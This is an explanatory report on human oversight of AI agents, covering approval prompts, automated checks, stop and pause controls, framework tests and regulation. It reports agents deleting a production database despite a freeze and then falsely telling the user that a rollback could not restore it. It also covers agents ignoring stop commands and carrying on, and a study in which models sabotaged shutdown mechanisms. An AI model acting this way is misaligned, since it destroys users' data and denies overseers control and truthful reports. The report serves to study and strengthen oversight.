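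The limit also has to be sensible. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order, which the FCA judged too high to be effective. Software also has to enforce the limit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but nothing enforced the instruction, and the agent started deleting messages from her inbox.

When a person has to decide, the prompt can include context that doesn't come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions using one of four designs. Half of the requests were unsafe.

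| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The summary for the invoice example stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked to the recorded events so the user could check it. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts in any form. The summary's advantage over the full log was uncertain, with a plausible range from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. The summary made no difference for violations that depended on several steps. A wrong summary could also mislead people, which the study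 didn't test.

The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 50 prompts a day, that is 28 minutes instead of 14, and users may respond by skimming. The remedies therefore work best together, with fixed limits for actions that should never happen, no prompts for those that are easy to undo, and enough context to judge the few that remain. Even then, people in this experiment approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests when half the requests were unsafe. They would probably miss more if unsafe requests were rare.

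### When software does the reviewing

Auto mode has replaced most prompts for many users. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

As Anthropic describes auto mode, a language model checks every action except file reads and edits inside the project folder and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

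The word "approved" would hide these differences, so a dashboard should use it only for decisions by people and label the other routes separately. A summary of one session might read: "214 actions: 150 ran under standing rules, 61 passed an automated check, 3 blocked, 0 reviewed by a person." For a human approval, the dashboard could record what the prompt displayed and how long it was open. A long interval doesn't prove that anyone read the prompt, but nobody could carefully read 711 warnings in 40 seconds.

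A count of blocked actions also needs an explanation. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the check and 10 of them are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's earlier tests, the check would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A panel reading "48 dangerous actions stopped" would be mostly wrong, and the two dangerous actions that got through would appear as "passed". The panel should call the 48 "possibly risky" and give the check's miss rate, along with the version and kind of actions tested.

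When Hossain and colleagues' monitor lacks the evidence to decide, it reports the case as "unknown" instead of safe. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The screen should also warn users when a job calls for their own review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but a user who relies on the default mode may never see a prompt for such a change.

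A dashboard that marks an action "Passed" also has to show what the software checked. Auto mode checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, not wrong answers, so it wouldn't stop an agent from wrongly entering the Lisbon hotel bill as 310 dollars.

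## Stop, pause and cancel controls

If a bad action gets past the prompts and automated checks, the operator can still try to stop the agent. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 20 had a documented way to do this, but a button marked "Stop" can do any of four things.

A stop, pause or cancel control can send the model a message telling it to stop, which works only if the model reads the message and acts on it. It can end the agent's running program, regardless of how the model responds. It can block the agent's next external action, such as a payment or an e-mail, while the program keeps running. Or it can undo what the agent has done, such as by restoring a database from a backup.

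Suppose an agent is submitting forty expense claims to a finance portal, and the operator presses "Stop" after the twelfth. If the button only sends the agent a request to stop, the agent might stop after the fifteenth claim, or never. Ending the process should stop it sooner, although a claim already sent may still arrive. Blocking the next action prevents the thirteenth claim. None of these withdraws the twelve claims already in the portal, so the operator also needs a way to undo them.

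### Two agents that kept going

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He declared a freeze by telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr found no way to enforce one on Replit. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the app's development version shared a database with the live one. Lemkin seems to have learned of the deletion afterwards. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he was still asking whether Replit had deleted the data since his last session.

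Lemkin had a working undo control, but the agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he had since learned. News reports also repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but that explanation is no better as evidence than the agent's false statement about the rollback.

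Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can't change code. Separating the databases is probably the strongest of these, because it protects live data even if the agent disregards its instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor works on the development database, so changes there don't directly modify live data.

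*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a director of alignment at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting messages in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails. This is apparently the incident Yan mentions, in which the user had told the agent to confirm before acting.

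| | Replit, 2025 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user saw | The loss, after it had happened | The deletions as they happened |
| What the user told the agent | Change nothing without permission | Stop |
| What worked | Rolling back the database | Ending the process at the computer |
| Outcome | The user recovered the data | More than 200 e-mails lost |

Wang and colleagues don't establish why the stop commands failed. The model may have read them and carried on, or the software may not have passed them on until the model finished a batch of deletions. The user would see the same thing in both cases, but better training might help only if the model received the commands and disregarded them.

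### Whether agents obey a halt

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports small experiments on agents that do receive the instruction to stop. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice telling it to issue no more commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

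The agents, which used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, didn't stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. They never mentioned the halt notice when it was in the command's output. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time, but only after finishing the work. An operator who reads "I was asked to halt" in an agent's final message could easily assume that the agent had halted.

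Results varied by model. In the same set-up, with the notice in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. Munirathinam then tested six models on a simulated task, with 20 trials each. Gemini stopped of its own accord in all 20 of its trials. The other five models did so in 8 of 100 trials combined, and none stopped in more than 5.

For comparison, Munirathinam wrote software that watched for the notice and ended the agent's run as soon as it appeared. The software stopped the agent in all 120 trials and interrupted none of the 60 runs without a notice. The perfect score follows from the design, because stopping no longer depended on the model.

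The notice came from the server, not the user, and an agent can be right to ignore instructions in a command's output, since attackers sometimes plant them there. The trials with a message in the conversation are closer to an operator typing "stop". Most of the models are also fairly old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But Munirathinam cites a much larger study by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials, in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

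### An e-mail sent during a pause

Even when software enforces a pause, the pause may cover less than the operator thinks. Developers often build agents on frameworks, which are ready-made software for calling tools, pausing for approval and cancelling runs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) sets out four guarantees that operators expect from these controls: none of a run's consequential actions take effect while it waits for approval, a rejected action never takes effect, resuming a run doesn't repeat an action that has already happened, and no more of the run's actions take effect after the operator sees a cancellation or timeout.

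Khan defines an action as taking effect when the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands over an e-mail for delivery. Khan infers the four guarantees from the controls' names, their documentation and advice to developers. No framework formally promises all four, but the documentation for LangGraph, one of the frameworks in the study, describes its approval control as pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole run.

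Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice and tell the supplier. The developer has put an approval step in front of the payment, and the model requests both actions at once. The framework runs them as two parallel branches (the times are invented):

| Time | Payment | E-mail | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Branch starts | Branch starts | "Running" |
| 14:00:01 | Waits for approval | Goes out, confirming payment | "Paused" |
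| 14:00:30 | The operator notices a wrong account number and rejects it | Already in the supplier's inbox | "Rejected" |

The word "Paused" is correct for the payment but not for the e-mail. The operator prevents the wrong payment, but the supplier now has a message saying the money is on its way. Reacting faster wouldn't have helped, because in the frameworks Khan tested, the parallel action finished before anyone could have submitted a decision. Khan also tried this with a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

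Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that recorded when each action took effect. The programs didn't use a language model, so the results don't depend on a model's choices.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Resuming repeated an action | Action took effect after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
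| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval before execution | Not tested | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that offered approval before execution let a parallel action run during the pause. CrewAI prompts for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause to test.

Actions took effect after cancellation in all six frameworks, but not in every set-up. In the Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that can keep running on its own. The framework reported the cancellation while the thread finished its work. In the three Python frameworks where Khan also tried a version of the tool that the framework could interrupt, it stopped cleanly. An operator can't tell from a "Cancel" button whether the running tool can be interrupted.

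The frameworks also handled timeouts differently. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had taken effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers put its built-in timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least prevents them from offering a control that won't work.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions scheduled on parallel branches for the same step as the approval ran during the pause. All 363 actions after the approval on its own branch and all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps waited. The developer in the example could have held back the e-mail by placing it after the approval.

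### How often models act in parallel

A parallel action can escape a pause only if something starts it alongside the action awaiting approval. To measure how often models cause this, Khan had four models attempt each of three tasks 100 times and ran their tool calls through LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%), a consequential action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

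Khan chose these three tasks because they tended to produce the problem. The test program also put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action ran during the pause every time a model grouped its calls. The 18% therefore measures how often these models grouped calls on these tasks, not how often approvals fail in real products.

In more realistic tasks, models usually made changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs written by other researchers. The models requested consequential actions in 71 of those turns, and never combined them with a harmless lookup, the pattern behind the 215 leaks. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, but Claude never did.

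The type of task seems to explain much of the difference. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan calls the gap "latent" because it stays hidden while models work one step at a time. A new model, or a setting that encourages parallel calls to save time, could expose it without any visible change to the dashboard.

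Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including repeated actions, cancelled runs that kept going and mishandled approvals. None described a parallel action that took effect while the user was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or users may not notice them. In the invoice example, the operator might learn about the e-mail only when the supplier asked where the money was.

### A gate outside the framework

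Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate. The tool has to submit each action to the gate and wait for a release before the action takes effect. The gate holds actions that need approval. It blocks actions that a person has rejected, that it has already released or that come from a cancelled run. A thread that keeps working after a cancellation can still finish its calculations, but the gate won't release its payment.

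When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through the gate, none took effect during the pause. The gate also caused little disruption in a small test with 20 customer-service jobs, releasing all 20 legitimate changes and typically adding about a millisecond to each.

The gate doesn't freeze the whole run, though. It would hold the supplier's e-mail only if the company had marked such e-mails as needing approval. It also can't recall an approved payment that is already on its way to the bank. If the gate goes down, every action that depends on it has to wait, which Khan considers the right choice for actions that nobody can reverse.

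The guarantees also hold only if every action passes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer connects the payment tool but forgets the e-mail tool, e-mails go out without passing through the gate. A dashboard could still show "100% of submitted actions gated", because those e-mails were never submitted. Calculating coverage from registered agents alone creates the same problem.

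Khan proposes having the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten e-mail tool would then produce an error the first time an agent used it, and someone would notice. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need separate restrictions.

### Stopping and repair in 695 incidents

A gate can prevent an action but can't reverse it, and public records contain many cases in which users could do neither. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched 3,754 records by product name, tag and title, and removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that didn't involve a real agent, an actual failure or a breakdown between the agent and people.

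The researchers developed 12 types of failure from the incidents themselves and allowed an incident to have more than one. They also coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead. To check consistency, two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure types. Four of the types concern control, intervention and repair:

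| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The user sees the problem too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| The user tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example of the type in the top row and the OpenClaw deletions as an example of a failed attempt to stop. In another case, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, so fast that even a perfect stop button would have been little use. The agent had used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but could also delete production data. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented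 the deletion, and a backup the agent could not access would have made it reversible.

When Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues argue from cases like this that designers can't simply add an undo button afterwards, because an operation can be reversed only if it leaves behind whatever the reversal needs.

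The counts don't measure how often stop controls fail. Successful stops, and failures that companies handle internally, rarely become public incidents. Many of the low-autonomy cases also involve chatbots that kept up unwanted behaviour after a user objected, which is different from a program that keeps deleting files. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

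Neither collection records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pause for approval or whether anyone could reverse the result. Researchers therefore can't use these records to compare different kinds of stop control. Wang and colleagues recommend adding such details to future reports.

### Measuring a stop control

A company can learn more about its own stop control by testing it on dummy accounts. The tester needs to record when the operator presses the button, when the screen shows "Stopped" and when the last action takes effect. Then

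stop delay = time of last action − time of button press

time the screen was wrong = time of last action − time "Stopped" appeared

If no action takes effect after the earlier of the two times, the result is zero.

Suppose an agent deletes five e-mails a second. The operator presses the stop button at 10:00:00, the screen shows "Stopped" at 10:00:01, and the mail server records the last deletion at 10:00:09. The agent deletes about 45 e-mails during this nine-second stop delay, about 40 of them in the eight seconds when the screen wrongly shows "Stopped". If the operator takes ten seconds to notice the problem and find the button, the agent deletes about 50 more before the operator presses it.

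The time of the last action should come from the mail server rather than the agent's own log, and the clocks have to agree. Khan's test programs similarly recorded each action when it took effect, not when the agent requested it.

Munirathinam's experiments suggest that testers should also run the same job without a stop, since an agent that was about to finish anyway can look as though it obeyed. The experiments also suggest recording separately whether the agent acknowledged the stop and whether it took any further action.

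The test should include the situations in which a control is most likely to fail:

| Situation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The operator presses "Stop" between two steps | The agent starts another action |
| The operator cancels during a slow action | The action takes effect after the screen shows "Cancelled" |
| One action awaits approval while another runs in parallel | The parallel action takes effect during the pause |
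| The operator resumes a paused run | An earlier action happens twice |
| The operator uses a phone instead of a computer | The agent carries on |
| The operator undoes a finished job | The restored data doesn't match the original |

The last test would have been useful to Lemkin, who could have learned that the rollback worked before he needed it.

A few successful trials don't prove much. If a control works in all of n independent trials, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

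1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 14% after 20 trials and 1% after 300. Repeating one situation also reveals nothing about the others. Khan's random workflows gave the same result every time an action had the same position relative to the approval, so a tester who never tried parallel actions could have run thousands of trials without finding the fault. The length of the pause made no difference either. Khan tried five lengths from zero to two seconds, 20 times each in LangGraph, and the parallel action ran during every one.

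Companies should repeat the tests when they change the model, the framework or the agent's tools. Khan's results apply to particular versions, and an update could fix a fault or introduce one. The same measurements would help an inspector check a legally required stop function, because a dashboard can have a stop button that works slowly.

Test results can also improve the display. After the operator presses Stop, the screen can show "Stopping" until the affected system confirms that the actions have ended. In the e-mail example, it would then change to "Stopped at 10:00:09. The agent deleted 45 messages after you pressed Stop." The operator would know right away how many messages to try to recover.

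## Rules for stating what oversight covers

The most specific rules about what a screen must show come from industries where a misleading screen has already contributed to an accident. Rules for AI are newer and more general. They require that people be able to understand, monitor and stop certain systems, but mostly don't specify what the display must show or how well the people watching it must perform.

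### Valve positions and bypassed safeguards

After Three Mile Island, where a light showed the command to a valve instead of the valve's position, the NRC told US nuclear plants to show the actual position. Its 1980 document *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* accepted either a reliable position sensor or a reliable sign of flow in the valve's discharge pipe. In 1982 the NRC added the basic requirement to its regulations, in 10 CFR 50.34(f), for plants then applying for construction permits. The control room must have direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, so a light that shows only an outgoing signal doesn't comply.

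The same regulation requires automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed. Crews usually bypass a system deliberately, to test or repair equipment, but a later shift may assume the equipment is available. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47, first issued in 1973, recommends an automatic indicator for any bypass expected more than once a year while the plant needs the system. The indicator covers the whole safety system, so operators don't have to work out from one closed valve that emergency cooling is unavailable. They can also switch it on by hand to flag a problem that the automatic circuits can't detect.

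Agent dashboards could use the same idea. Many Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so such bypasses happen far more than once a year. By the nuclear guide's logic, a supervisor's screen would show "approval prompts off" for each of those sessions for as long as the bypass lasted. Listing the mode on a settings page would be a poor substitute, because a supervisor would look there only if they already suspected a bypass.

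A bypass indicator mainly shows which safeguards someone has switched off. It can miss a safeguard that has broken without anyone knowing, the fault grid regulators had to deal with after 2003.

### A monitor for the alarm system

TOP-010-1(i), a NERC reliability standard that took effect in April 2018, addresses the failure that left FirstEnergy's operators without alarms. Only computer staff were notified of that failure. The standard requires companies that run transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor", which notifies their system operators when the alarm processor fails.

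In its guidance on the standard, NERC gives heartbeat and watchdog programs as examples of alarm processor monitors. It advises companies to build the monitor so that it keeps running if the alarm processor stalls.

The standard also requires each company to have criteria for judging the quality of its real-time data, a way to indicate that quality to the operator, and a procedure for dealing with poor data. Transmission companies must do the same for the analysis they run on the data. A companion standard, IRO-018-1(i), places similar duties on regional coordinators such as MISO.

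TOP-010-1(i) lets companies write their own quality criteria and sets no deadline in seconds or minutes for reporting a failed alarm processor. Even a notice ten minutes after the failure would have been useful before the 2003 blackout.

### Limits, alerts and kill functions in trading

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, is mostly about preventing bad orders. A broker with access to a market must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule relies on the automatic block and doesn't require a risk screen to show a position beside its limit, which Knight Capital's screen didn't do.

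The EU's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), is more specific about people and time. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

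RTS 6 defines "kill functionality" as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. This is narrower than the name suggests because it does not reverse completed trades, so it would not have undone those Knight had already made.

Another control in RTS 6 fits the Knight case better. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it. A company could apply this to an AI agent by halting it after, say, ten payments to the same supplier and naming the person who may restart it.

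### What the EU AI Act requires of a display

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that fills in expense claims probably would not. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

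According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could change it. For example, the provider of a recruiting agent might have to disclose that the agent ranks applicants with foreign qualifications less accurately. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

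These details go in a document that the operator may not have open while looking at the dashboard. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, but it doesn't require the limits to appear on the screen. A provider could disclose the weakness on page 40 of the instructions while the dashboard shows "412 applicants screened" and a green tick. A regulator could argue that the tick makes the output harder to interpret correctly, though the article doesn't mention conflicts between the instructions and the display.

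Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The Act requires each of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

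Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard this duty is to enforce and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The duty is hard to enforce partly because awareness is a state of mind. A provider can point to a training slide or a banner saying "AI can make mistakes", but neither is evidence that overseers catch more errors. Participants in the flight simulator experiments knew the automation was imperfect and still missed many of its failures.

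Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for only one kind of system. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The article doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum accuracy for reviewers.

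The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, in most cases, keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

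Together, the three articles cover most of the steps from a fault to its correction. The operator needs information, competence, authority and a working control. But a deployer could meet the staffing duty by appointing a qualified person with full authority who could still miss most of the faults.

### Postponed dates and an unfinished standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

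The European standard that would fill in the details is still a draft. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal duties it covers. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, referred to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split that document into three parts. DIN published the part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in Germany in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October.

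The draft's table of contents, which DIN publishes for free, suggests that it will be much more concrete than Article 14. The draft has separate clauses on how quickly people need to react, what to do when no human could intervene in time, how overseers might become overloaded, and how to move to a safe state. It also distinguishes between reviewing work afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously.

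The clause titled "Testing for automation bias" comes closest to a measured catch rate. Testers could plant wrong recommendations and count how many the overseers accept, or they could just ask overseers whether they know what automation bias is. The clause's value will depend on which kind of test the final standard allows and whether it sets a pass mark.

### Voluntary standards and the EDPS's guidance

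ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, treats control as something engineers design and test. It covers whether a person can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, and how control passes between the system and a person, including the cost of that transfer and uncertainty during it. This usefully adds to the stop button in Article 14, because an operator who takes over an agent halfway through a job needs time to find out what it has done. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

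IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for autonomous systems, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. For users, the lower levels involve documentation and interactive training. At level 3, users can ask for an explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 adds continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

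A higher level means that more explanation is available, but users may not find more faults as a result. In the experiments on agents' traces, extra explanation often raised confidence more than accuracy. An agent could reach level 3 by giving a fluent account of its last action that leaves out the mistake.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more sceptical about oversight than either standard. Its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists common assumptions about oversight and gives a case in which each one failed. For instance, between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Staff could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

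On interface design, the EDPS warns that even the colours used to display a decision can make an operator more likely to accept it hastily. It recommends giving people control early enough to react, and avoiding overloaded screens and oversimplified language. It also recommends confidence scores, though experiments on them have had mixed results.

The EDPS is cautious about sampling, in which people review only some of a system's decisions. Reviewers usually see a decision after it has taken effect, and the review doesn't protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. A dashboard could therefore label decisions "subject to human review" even if a reviewer reads only one case in 50, a week later.

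The guidance also recommends regular external audits of how people and systems work together. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. An auditor would need to know how often people agreed when the system was wrong, as with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

### Whether any rule requires a measured catch rate

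A catch rate is the share of faults that people find and stop. None of the binding rules described here sets a minimum or requires an organisation to measure it.

| Rule | Information people must get | Control they must have | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules after Three Mile Island | Valve position; bypassed safety systems | – | How often crews respond correctly |
| TOP-010-1(i) | Data quality; failure of the alarm processor | – | Quality criteria; speed of the notice |
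| Rule 15c3-5 | Immediate reports of executed trades | Automatic blocks on orders | Screen design; size of the limits |
| RTS 6 | Alerts within five seconds | Cancelling unexecuted orders | How often staff act on an alert |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Limits and tested accuracy, in the instructions | Override and stop | What the screen shows; how fast a stop works |

The accuracy figure in Article 13 describes the AI system alone, though it is easy to mistake for the share of errors the overseer catches. Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases. If the overseer catches 80% of its errors and changes no correct decisions, 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If the overseer catches only 20%, 4% are wrong, but the instructions could state 95% accuracy in both cases.

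The EDPS comes closest to recommending disclosure of a catch rate. In guidance that draws on work by the legal scholar Johann Laux, it proposes that institutions share the results of empirical tests of human oversight and state whether the oversight is genuine or symbolic and whether it relies on AI. But the EDPS says the guidance isn't a legal interpretation, so nobody has to follow it.

Regulators have some reasons not to set a single required catch rate. Catching 90% of obvious errors may be worth less than catching 50% of subtle ones, and a company that has to reach a target could plant easy faults. A rate suitable for expense claims would be far too low for a hospital. These are good arguments against a universal minimum, but much weaker ones against making a company measure its own rate and describe the test.

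### The case for regulating agent interfaces

Most proposals for governing agents target the model or the infrastructure around it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that the interface is a better target for some purposes. It examines 22 agent systems and identifies six features that a law could require: visible plans and actions, ways to interrupt or take over, a supervised mode for sensitive sites, rules set by the user, editable memory, and a display of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent.

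Their main argument is that a rule about the interface can force changes to the underlying system. A developer that has to offer a working takeover button must build an agent that can hand over its work. Other fields have precedents, such as the legal requirement for an unsubscribe option in marketing e-mails. Users can also see whether an interface has a required feature, but they can't see whether a model has an internal safeguard.

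Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that developers have little commercial reason to add. Many products already show the agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show the health of the sandbox, such as its age or whether anything appears to have leaked out. Requiring dashboards to show sandbox health is close to the nuclear rule on bypassed safety systems, because the screen must show when a protection may not be working.

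The approach could also produce more overstatement. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor measure of sandbox health could lead users to think a broken sandbox is safe, and that users in a supervised mode may not pay attention. The frameworks in Khan's tests that let a parallel action run during a pause would have satisfied a law that required only a "Pause" button.

For this reason, the list of features may matter less than another of their recommendations, that safety institutes and independent evaluators check that each required feature exists "and behaves as expected". A test of behaviour is also less likely to become outdated than a rule about buttons. For example, regulators could require that no consequential action takes effect after the screen shows "Stopped", whatever the control looks like.

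### Who may stop a system, and on what evidence

Even a stop control that works needs someone to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man later died. The stop button was marked, and anyone could have pressed it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the case to argue that stopping depends on institutions as well as equipment. A law has to settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts.

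By that standard, Perez finds most AI rules incomplete. Of 40 laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything. Only three of those, the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law, cover a system in operation. Vietnam's law allocates duties most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible state agencies can require a suspension.

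The EU Act doesn't define a "safe state" or specify how to reach one. Suppose a recruiting agent is sending 400 rejection e-mails and an overseer stops it after 200. Stopping there may be safe if the rejections were right, but if the agent's ranking of candidates was faulty, 200 people have already received a wrong decision. Perez also notes that the Act sets out who must notify whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

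Another weakness is what Perez calls the self-judging trigger. The deployer must suspend a system when the deployer has reason to consider that normal use may present a risk, but it monitors the system using the provider's instructions. The deployer may have no independent way to find a risk that the instructions omit. The provider, which usually knows more, has an interest in keeping the system running.

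The Act partly identifies who makes decisions. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with authority, and Article 14 requires that they be able to interrupt the system. Within one company, that can be enough to identify who is responsible for stopping the system. These requirements are less helpful when one firm runs the model, another runs the agent's software and a third owns the affected accounts. Stopping the model may leave earlier instructions running, and shutting down the agent's server doesn't prevent someone from restarting the agent elsewhere.

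Perez's own incident study also suggests that naming a decision-maker wouldn't be enough for agents. Two language models coded about 1,400 reports of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms. Like other counts of public incidents, the 80% isn't a failure rate for stop controls. But the difference between the groups supports testing agents' controls as well as assigning authority over them.

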